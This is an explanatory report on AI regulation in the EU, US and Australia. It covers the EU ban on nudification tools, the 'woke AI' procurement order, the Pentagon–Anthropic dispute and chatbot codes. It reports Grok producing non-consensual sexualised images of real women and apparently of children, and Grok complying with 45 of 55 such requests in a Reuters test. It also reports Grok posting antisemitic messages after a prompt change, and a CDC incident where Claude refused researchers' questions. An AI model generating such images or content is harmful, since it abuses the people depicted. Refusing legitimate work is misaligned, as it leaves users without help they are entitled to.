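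Models that anyone can download are harder to judge. Their developers cannot see how people use them and cannot repair copies that have already been downloaded. The recitals allow for this when describing what a provider must do about reported misuse, but they do not define a significant technical modification. If a programmer can delete a separate filter in two minutes, a regulator could reasonably call that change insignificant and hold the developer responsible for the result. Retraining the model to undo its refusals is more likely to count as significant.

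A company may still sell a tool for making explicit images of real adults if it can reliably collect and demonstrate their consent. Developers of general assistants have no obvious way to do that, so it is simpler for them to have the assistant refuse all such requests.

### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A group with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, and a small company with a turnover of €2 million up to €140,000. The smaller fine may be too little to deter a "nudify" business, whose only service is undressing people in photographs.

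National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, but the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if one corporate group made both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, or if the system is embedded in a very large online platform. Grok appears to meet both conditions, since xAI develops its model and Grok is built into the social network X.

The first official action was to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps from reaching users, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Officials made the request under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Such a request can lead to an investigation but does not mean that a company has broken the law, as Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* noted.

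Specialists expect the ban to have a limited effect. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), thinks it will make such images harder to produce and will at least force large companies to think more about protective measures. Services hosted outside the EU will be harder to reach. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, believes the bar for protection is too high because victims must show that they are identifiable in the image, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026).

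### What developers' policies already said

The main companies had written similar rules into their policies before the Grok episode:

- Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI, in its December 2024 version, ruled out non-consensual intimate imagery and anything related to child sexual abuse or exploitation.
- xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 ruled out depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner" and sexualising or exploiting children.
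- OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ruled out non-consensual intimate content and child sexual abuse material, including material made partly or wholly by AI.

In April 2024 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Stability AI and two smaller firms also endorsed principles drawn up by Thorn, a child-safety organisation. They promised to keep child sexual abuse material out of their training data and to test whether their models could produce it. xAI was not among the original group.

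The written rules at xAI differed little from those of the other companies. xAI's wording left a gap for pictures of women in bikinis, which are not clearly pornographic, but its rule on children had no such gap. The companies differed more in how their products responded when users asked for sexual images.

### The Grok episode

Grok's image tools were permissive from the start. In August 2025 xAI released a video feature with a "spicy" setting, and a reporter at The Verge found that it produced a video of Taylor Swift topless, though the reporter had not asked for nudity. In late December, X let users edit any picture on the platform with Grok without the poster's permission. People began replying to women's photographs with requests to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly under the original pictures, where the women and their followers could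 see them.

Entrevue writes that Grok contributed to "millions" of non-consensual explicit images but does not explain how they were counted. Two estimates from January 2026 that include their methods are also in the millions, but they measure a broader category.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok had posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. From this sample, it estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times gave a lower figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, out of 4.4 million images posted over nine days.

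The campaign group's definition of "sexualised" included people in underwear or swimwear. The group also did not examine users' requests, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures Grok had invented, or tell who had consented. The number of images that would breach the EU's ban is therefore smaller than 3 million, perhaps much smaller. But even 1% of 3 million would be 30,000 images in less than two weeks.

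xAI changed the product in stages. On 9 January it limited image requests to Grok on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of users but left the paying ones able to continue. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, whether or not the user paid. It also promised to block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal.

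These limits did not work well at first. Reuters reporters tested them by giving Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues and asking for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of the first 55 requests. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests. The test was small, and the reporters were looking for failures, but it compared the companies' products directly and is the best evidence that Grok was the exception.

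Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. On 26 January the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act over whether it had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. Those proceedings could not settle whether a company may sell an image generator without such safeguards.

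### How the ban entered the Omnibus

The Commission's original Omnibus proposal, published in November 2025, contained no such ban, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. By mid-March 2026, both the Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament wanted one.

The member states' written comments, which the Council of the European Union (2026) collected in late February, show some of the change. Ireland supported a new prohibition in Article 5 on systems that enable abuse material and non-consensual intimate content, but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Another comment warned against duplicating existing EU law. On 10 March, *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries' position* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Council had added the ban at the last minute, after France, Spain, Germany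 and Slovakia threatened to block the whole file. The Council adopted its position on 13 March.

The threat was credible because the Omnibus was urgent. Unless it passed by August, companies would have faced the duties for high-risk AI systems that it postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. Governments that wanted this delay therefore had a strong reason to accept the ban too. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticised the delays and the way legislators had handled the new bans.

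In Parliament, centre-right and centre-left members reached a deal on 11 March. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) credited the deal to a scandal, regulators' anger and a coalition of 57 members. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member who helped design the ban, told Entrevue that the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem. He had decided that "instead of reprimanding platforms, we should tackle the technology behind it and ban it".

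According to Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus update*, Parliament's version of the ban covered intimate images of identifiable people and exempted anyone who had "effective safety measures" in place. The Council's version also covered child sexual abuse material. The agreement they reached in May covers both subjects, adds audio, and replaces "effective" with "reasonable and adequate". A provider can now argue that a further safeguard would have been unreasonable for its system, but it must still show that its existing safeguards are reliable.

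The final Omnibus does not name Grok, X or xAI. It refers to the "widespread use", since the AI Act was adopted, of systems that make such images, and specifically mentions "nudification" applications. The case that Grok influenced the ban therefore depends on the timing, press accounts and legislators' statements. The timing is persuasive because nudification apps had existed for years when the Commission left them out of its proposal, and the Grok episode was the most conspicuous event between that proposal and the Council's reversal.

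### Where the standard came from

The wording of the ban only partly supports the reading that developers set the standard. On that reading, they had agreed to refuse requests for non-consensual sexual images, a competitor departed from that standard, and the law forced it to comply.

The ban's prohibitions come mostly from older law. The definition of child sexual abuse material dates from 2011. The adjectives that describe valid consent closely follow the EU's data protection law, and no developer's policy uses them. The Omnibus also aligns the ban with a 2024 directive on violence against women, which requires member states to criminalise making sexual deepfakes and sharing them publicly without consent. Legislators could therefore have judged such images unacceptable without OpenAI's usage policies.

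Victims had made the same case for years. Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, sued over fake pornographic images of herself in 2024, and a study by the think tank Agora Digital Transformation linked 50 members of the European Parliament to deepfake pornography. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the Omnibus, explained the ban only in terms of the people in the pictures and did not mention what other AI companies were doing. TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* quotes him describing those people as "a schoolgirl, a colleague, a mother, a daughter".

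Criminal law and campaigns do not explain the ban's timing, however, because both already existed in November 2025. They also dealt mainly with the people who make and share images, whereas the ban makes the company behind the tool responsible. Grok made that change easier to argue for, because a large company had offered the tool to millions of people and prosecuting its users one by one would have been slow.

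Developers' practice probably had the most influence on the rules about safeguards. AI companies already used refusal training and prompt filters, and the recitals measure a provider's safeguards against the state of the art, which the better-protected products help to define. ChatGPT and Gemini had also shown that a popular image tool could refuse these requests and remain useful, so xAI could hardly claim that the ban made image generation impossible. But the Omnibus never attributes a rule to a company's policy, so this influence can only be inferred from its vocabulary.

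Copying the policies would have changed little, since xAI already had one. The ban adds a duty to make the refusal work and a fine for failing to do so. But it restricts xAI less than the history suggests, because many of the pictures that caused the outrage showed women in bikinis or underwear. X promised in January 2026 to stop Grok from making those. If it broke that promise, a picture that left the woman's intimate parts covered would still fall outside the ban, and she would have to seek a remedy under other laws.

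## US government purchasing rules

The EU's ban covers every company that offers an image tool in the European market. The US federal government has instead tried to influence AI models through its purchasing, so its conditions bind only companies that sell to it, directly or through a contractor. President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" says that the government should "be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace" but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology, according to a passage quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

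Government purchasing conditions can also affect the chatbots the public uses, because training a large model is expensive and a developer may prefer to retrain one model for everybody. But if a separate system prompt, filter or contract is enough to meet the conditions, the developer can leave its general product unchanged. Anthropic already sells national security agencies a version called Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers get.

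Under the "woke AI" order, federal buyers ask for truthful and politically neutral answers, which several developers already claimed to provide. The Defense Department has also asked developers to give up their own limits on how it uses their models, and Anthropic refused.

### The order on "woke AI"

Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025. Its opening section, reproduced in the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. This was apparently Google's Gemini, whose pictures drew ridicule in early 2024. A developer's choice therefore contributed to this rule as a mistake for others to avoid.

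Agencies may buy only large language models (the kind behind chatbots) that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** The model must answer factual questions truthfully and prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. It must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** The model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

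Under the exception, a chatbot may write a one-sided speech for a legislator's assistant who asks for one in favour of a carbon tax. A developer might also argue that publishing a system prompt makes any political instruction in it readily visible to users, but the order does not make clear whether publication is enough.

The order's principles can conflict. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, a truthful answer will favour one side of a political argument. An agency that disliked the answer could call it dogma, and the order gives no test for telling dogma from fact. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, objected that agencies would withhold contracts according to their own definitions of truth and neutrality. It expected the order to promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

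### What vendors must supply

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, 120 days to issue guidance, according to Akin's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Its director, Vought, issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December, three weeks late. Agencies had to put the principles into new contracts from that day and update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. They should amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB renews it.

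Every vendor of a language model must supply four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Large developers already published most of these. Vought acknowledges this, describing an acceptable use policy as a document "typically drafted by the original LLM developer". The minimum therefore makes developers' existing paperwork a condition of sale, much as the EU Code did with model specifications. Complying takes OpenAI or Google almost no extra work, and a smaller vendor that resells their models can pass on their documents.

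An agency that wants more assurance, for example about a chatbot that serves the public, can request items from an optional list, including system prompts (which the EU Code also covers), the types of output that filters block, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. Agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights (its parameters).

Agencies should make the requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract for default if a model breaks the principles and the vendor refuses to correct it. A vendor that agrees to fix the problem keeps the contract, so one bad answer should not be enough to end it.

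The guidance does not set a threshold for neutrality. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The guidance exempts national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to apply it there where practicable. For models under free open-source licences, agencies only need to carry out their own checks.

### Grok's instructions and the wording of the order

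The order's wording most closely matches xAI's instructions to Grok. In May 2025, after an unauthorised change made Grok raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI began publishing its system prompts. In one, xAI told Grok to stick to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality". The order came two months later, and its principles are called "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

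The two shared terms make some influence plausible, but they could have come from other sources. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, had been promising a "truth-seeking" AI since 2023, so a drafter could have picked up the phrase without reading a prompt. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec also had a chapter called "Seek the truth together", which instructed the model not to pursue its own agenda. "Neutrality" is an ordinary word for a government to use about its suppliers.

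Grok also shows that telling a chatbot to be truthful guarantees little. In early July 2025, while still asking Grok for truth, xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X, and xAI deleted the new instruction. An agency could have learned what xAI wanted by reading the prompt, but not how Grok would behave.

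### How OpenAI and Anthropic measured political bias

Both companies published tests of their own between the order and OMB's guidance. They measured different things.

In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI tested its models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with versions for each topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model scored the answers for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found little bias in answers to neutral questions and moderate bias in answers to emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly conservative ones. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors.

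OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. Because most people ask ChatGPT about homework, recipes or code, the rate among political answers could be much higher.

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic compared models' answers to paired requests. A pair might ask for one essay defending Republican health policy and another defending the Democrats'. A model would fail if it wrote three careful paragraphs for one party and a few weak sentences for the other. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and had Claude grade the answers. The test also checked whether models acknowledged opposing views and how often they refused.

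In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The top four are too close to rank with confidence, especially since Anthropic, a competitor, chose the questions and supplied the grader. Anthropic published the test so that others could repeat it.

Neither test measures whether an answer is true. A model could score perfectly on Anthropic's test by writing two equally persuasive essays full of invented statistics. The tests therefore fit the order's neutrality principle better than its truth-seeking principle.

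Anthropic's method may have influenced the government's guidance. Vought's only example of a bias test that an agency can ask about is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", and he issued the guidance four weeks after Anthropic published its paired prompts. But researchers had long tested for bias by changing one detail of a prompt and comparing the answers, so OMB could have taken the idea from them. Agencies don't have to ask for such tests, so a vendor with no paired-prompt results can still win a contract.

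The order probably had some influence on the companies too. Both had worked on political neutrality before July 2025, but the order gave federal customers a reason to ask for evidence, and both companies published their figures within four months. This may be the order's most important effect on ordinary users, since OpenAI was testing the models that the public uses.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

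The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted its suppliers to impose fewer rules. The best record of the department's dispute with Anthropic is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department was already looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions, so they were only contract terms. While they were in place, the Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret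 facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute then developed over about five months:

- Autumn 2025: The Department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.
- 9 January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.
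- 24 February: Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.
- 26 February: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused.
- 27 February: Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.
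- 3 March: Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.
- 4 March: Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Department, emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to be trusted with lethal decisions, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. "All lawful uses" offers no protection against such surveillance, since the complaint is that the law permits too much. Anthropic did not claim a right to judge individual operations, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

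The Department argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses its tools. In support, Michael said that during the negotiations in December, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. A commander could hardly depend on that in combat. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued similarly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, that a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier of critical technology should not keep control over lawful military uses.

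That argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does not justify Hegseth's announcement that even contractors with no military use for Claude would have to stop using it.

### What OpenAI accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns. Hours after the break on 27 February, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected two principles: no domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons.

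As written, these subjects are close to Anthropic's two limits, but the companies differed over who would define them. Altman described principles that the Department already recognised in law and policy, whereas Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would apply even if the law allowed the use. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He was not a neutral observer, because OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's customer.

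OpenAI's acceptance weakened Anthropic's position, whatever the details were, because a buyer can insist on a term much more easily when a comparable supplier has agreed to it. The stricter developer lost the customer, which is the effect of competition that MacAskill and Davidson's critics predict. But Anthropic did not give in, and the Department's demand did not require it to change the Claude that the public uses.

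### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued over one designation in California and over the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The courts considered much the same events but applied different laws.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
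| Who can pose a "supply chain risk" | An "adversary" | "Any person", even without hostile intent |
| Why the Department acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to give Anthropic a hearing first | Violated its right to due process | Harmless error |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the idea that Anthropic might sabotage its own model. The government had backed away from its claim that the company could access Claude after delivery, and its officials had kept seeking contracts with a supplier they called hostile. She also blocked Trump's instruction at the agencies that had acted on it, but left the Department "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The government can therefore still make "any lawful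 use" a condition of sale, despite Anthropic's victory. The ruling only stops it from punishing a company more widely for speaking out.

The D.C. Circuit went further in the government's favour. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company cannot alter the model afterwards. The majority's evidence included Claude's refusals. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes an agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions. This appears to be the 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. Judge Lin had treated that incident as a minor problem that Anthropic helped to fix.

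Because refusals were used as evidence, the ruling matters for AI character as well as for contracts. If a model's trained refusals can count as a security risk, a company that wants defence work has a reason to train its models to refuse less. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) warned that the government could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

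The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that FASCSA also requires malicious intent. In the California case, civil liberties groups had argued in the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) that Claude's safeguards are design choices protected by the First Amendment. On that view, the government may decline to buy a model because of what it refuses to do, but may not penalise the developer for building it that way.

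Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

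For now, the Department can keep Anthropic out of its contracts and tell its contractors to remove Claude from their work for it. According to Mondaq, contractors do not have to do so until a contracting officer instructs them in writing. Michael said on television on 20 November that the Department was not using Claude for "war activities". In remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management. According to the court record, however, only surveillance and autonomous warfare remained in dispute.

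### The same demand for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, tried to extend the Pentagon's term to the rest of the government. On 6 March 2026, a week after Trump's instruction, it published a draft clause for all its AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have given the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden any conflicting terms from the vendor or the developer.

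Under another provision, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the vendor's or developer's "discretionary policies", but the vendor would not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. For example, if an agency wanted fake phishing emails to train its staff and a filter blocked the request, the vendor would apparently have to switch the filter off. If the model itself declined because of its training, the vendor could leave it as it is. The draft would therefore have removed the parts of a model's character that are easiest to change, but not those instilled by training.

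The draft also included the "woke AI" principles and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma. It would have let the government test models with its own secret benchmarks, and a vendor that lost its contract for breaking the principles would have had to pay reasonable costs of removing the system. A single clause would therefore have required developers to build certain behaviour into their models and leave out some of their own rules.

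The draft quickly drew objections, including "grave concerns" about the licence in *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) by ARI, an advocacy group. On 17 June GSA published a narrower version about protecting data in language models. This version pulled back from the licence for any lawful purpose, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also capped the removal costs and gave vendors written notice and a chance to correct a breach before losing a contract. The revised clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when GSA received *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors.

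The retreat matters for competition because a clause in GSA's standard contracts would have applied to far more sales than Hegseth's instruction does, including sales by companies that resell a developer's model. It would have made the Pentagon's preference something close to a general federal baseline. Hegseth's instruction covers only defence contracts, and a developer can serve that market with a separate product.

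### California's purchasing order

California has used its purchasing power to ask for more safeguards, whereas the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove a limit on surveillance. In March 2026 Governor Newsom signed an executive order that gave state agencies 120 days to recommend new certifications for AI vendors. A vendor would have to explain how it prevents illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights, including unlawful surveillance.

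Newsom also responded to the Anthropic dispute. His order told the state's information security chief to review federal supply chain risk designations independently, so that California could keep buying from a company if the state considered its designation improper.

A developer can probably sell to both governments by giving a federal agency a contract without usage limits and showing California the filters on a different version. The demands about bias are harder to meet separately, because the federal order treats some efforts to counter discrimination as bias, while California treats a failure to prevent discrimination as a defect. A developer that trains one model for both customers has to find answers that neither will reject.

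Federal agencies may also ask a developer what it has changed to comply with California's rules. The optional list in Vought's guidance covers changes made to comply with rules from any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government", which includes American states as well as foreign countries. An agency could therefore ask OpenAI whether it had altered ChatGPT to comply with Adam's Law. At the time, the administration was also trying to displace state AI laws by other means.

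## Australia's industry codes and China's rules on human-like chatbots

A developer that dislikes a US purchasing condition can give up the sale and keep its other customers. Australia's codes and China's measures apply to companies that serve the public, so a developer can avoid them only by changing its product or leaving the market. Industry associations drafted Australia's rules on AI companions, which a regulator then made binding, while government bodies wrote China's. Yet China's measures include more of the safeguards that American developers had adopted voluntarily, such as warnings about long sessions. If chatbot safeguards came mainly from companies, Australia's codes should include more of them than China's measures do.

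### How an Australian code becomes binding

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 records Parliament's intention that industry associations should write codes for their own parts of the online industry. The eSafety Commissioner, who heads the online safety regulator, decides whether to register them. The eSafety Commissioner's *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes* gives the main dates for the codes that cover chatbots:

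1. **Request:** On 1 July 2024 the Commissioner asked five associations to draft codes that would keep children away from age-restricted material. She also published a paper with specific measures for them to consider.
2. **Drafting:** The associations consulted the public in October and November 2024 and submitted their drafts in February and March 2025.
3. **Review:** The Commissioner may register a code only if it provides "appropriate community safeguards". In April 2025 she told the associations that, in her preliminary view, none of the drafts did.
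4. **Revision:** The associations submitted new drafts in May. The Commissioner accepted three and asked for changes to the rest, which the associations returned in July.
5. **Registration:** On 9 September 2025 she registered the remaining six, including those on chatbots. They took effect on 9 March 2026.

If the Commissioner rejects a code, she can write a binding standard herself. She had written two during an earlier round of codes on illegal material, so the associations had reason to take her objections seriously.

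They also had a reason to prefer a code to a standard. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025), the regulator can take a company to court for breaching a standard, but a company that breaches a code may first receive a direction to comply and risks a penalty only if it ignores that direction. The maximum penalty is A$9.9 million for an individual (30,000 penalty units of A$330 each) and five times that, A$49.5 million, for a company.

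Once registered, a code binds every company in the relevant part of the industry, including those that belong to no association and never saw a draft. The EU's code binds only its signatories. A small companion app based overseas must comply with the Australian code if it serves users in Australia. Jennifer Duxbury, who led the drafting of the AI code for one of the associations, told Reuters that "any service operating in Australia is responsible for understanding its legal obligations", in a report that iTnews carried as *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines*.

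### Who drafted the chatbot rules

Duxbury's association is the Digital Industry Group (DIGI), whose members include Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. The eSafety Commissioner's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025) lists three other associations that helped draft the code for stand-alone chatbots. Two represent telecommunications companies and the third electronics suppliers such as Amazon, Samsung and Sony. DIGI and one of the telecommunications associations also drafted the code for chatbots inside social networks. A video-game association helped with the code for messaging services and online games.

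The regulator names some of the associations' members, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Character.AI or any specialist companion company. Its lists are incomplete, but they suggest that large platforms and telecommunications companies had more say over the rules for companion start-ups than the start-ups did.

The eSafety Commissioner acknowledges in its *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025) that the codes "adopt some key good practice measures already being implemented by major platforms". This is good evidence that companies' practice influenced the codes in general. But the regulator does not name the practices or link them to chatbots, and it says the codes also create new obligations.

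Much of what the codes require of chatbots comes from government. The definitions of restricted material build on Australia's classification system for films, games and publications. The Commissioner's 2024 paper had already suggested age checks proportionate to risk, and the regulator cites similar rules in Britain, Ireland and Singapore. The associations' drafts covered stand-alone companion chatbots but not those built into social networks and messaging services. In June 2025 the Commissioner asked the associations to cover these too, and they did.

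### What the codes require of chatbots

The code for stand-alone chatbots, the eSafety Commissioner's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), applies according to what a chatbot can produce. It restricts five kinds of material:

- pornographic images and video
- explicit descriptions of sexual activity
- material that encourages suicide, self-injury or eating disorders, or explains how to engage in them
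- realistic images of shocking violence
- encouragement of serious violence against people, or instructions for it

The code's main duties for generative AI do not apply to a chatbot whose controls make the risk of such output "immaterial". A general assistant that reliably refuses requests for it may therefore need no age checks. This gives developers a strong reason to have an effective refusal policy, though the code does not require them to copy any company's.

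Other providers must assess how likely Australian children are to generate each kind of material. If the risk is high, the provider must check users' ages and keep children out of the service, or at least away from that material. If the risk is moderate, it must either check ages or block the material with technical measures, which it must test regularly. If the risk is low, it doesn't have to do either. A service made mainly to produce restricted material automatically counts as high-risk.

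If a companion app writes explicit scenes on request and many teenagers use it, its provider would probably have to put it in the highest tier and check users' ages. The provider could use photo identification, a credit card check, an estimate of age from the user's face or a parent's confirmation, but asking users to tick a box saying they are over 18 is not enough. It could also stop the app from writing explicit scenes for anyone. The Australian code restricts descriptions as well as images, so it covers written sexual role-play with minors, which California's 2025 law appears to miss.

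The rules for social networks and messaging services are narrower. They cover chatbots designed to simulate a friendship or an intimate relationship, and exclude assistants designed for tasks or factual answers.

The code requires a high-risk service to have a page of safety information that includes ways to contact counselling and support services. Unlike California's crisis protocols, its measures for generative AI do not require the chatbot itself to refer a suicidal user to a crisis line.

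### Emotional dependence and the duty of care

The codes do not cover emotional dependence. A chatbot could tell a 13-year-old that it loves her and beg her not to log off, and still comply if it produced no restricted material. This omission is weak evidence that the associations were protecting their members, because the Commissioner had asked them only for codes on age-restricted material.

A year later, in October 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be a "wake up call" for Parliament. The government then accepted independent MP Kate Chaney's amendment to its digital duty of care bill. The amendment covers chatbots that both imitate emotional closeness and lead a child to depend on them instead of on other people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026).

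A chatbot's conduct must meet both parts of that test. A warm tone alone would not be enough, and neither would daily use for homework. The amendment does not ban children from using chatbots, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* noted.

The House of Representatives passed the amended bill on 28 October. Parliament passed the duty-of-care legislation on 25 November, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). If the Senate kept the House's wording, Australia's rule on emotional dependence came from politicians, even though the country had already asked industry to write rules for the same products.

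### How chatbot companies responded in Australia

A week before the codes took effect, Reuters examined the 50 most popular text-based AI products. It tested how they answered requests for restricted content, read their published policies and asked the companies about their plans:

| Response to the codes | Products |
|---|---|
| Age assurance, introduced or announced | 9 |
| Filters for everyone, or a plan to block Australian users | 11 |
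| No apparent steps | 30 |

Products including ChatGPT, Claude and the companion app Replika had begun to introduce age assurance or general filters. HammerAI planned to withdraw from Australia. Candy AI, Pi, Kindroid and Nomi told Reuters they would comply but did not explain how. Character.AI banned open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025 amid American lawsuits, so the Australian code was probably not the main reason.

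The companies behind the 30 products with no apparent steps towards compliance were not necessarily about to break the rules. They had until September 2026 to finish their first risk assessments, and some of the products may have turned out to be low-risk. Companies with reasonable grounds for delay, such as major engineering work, also had until 9 September to comply fully. The review is therefore better evidence that many companies were unprepared than that 60% of the market ignored the law.

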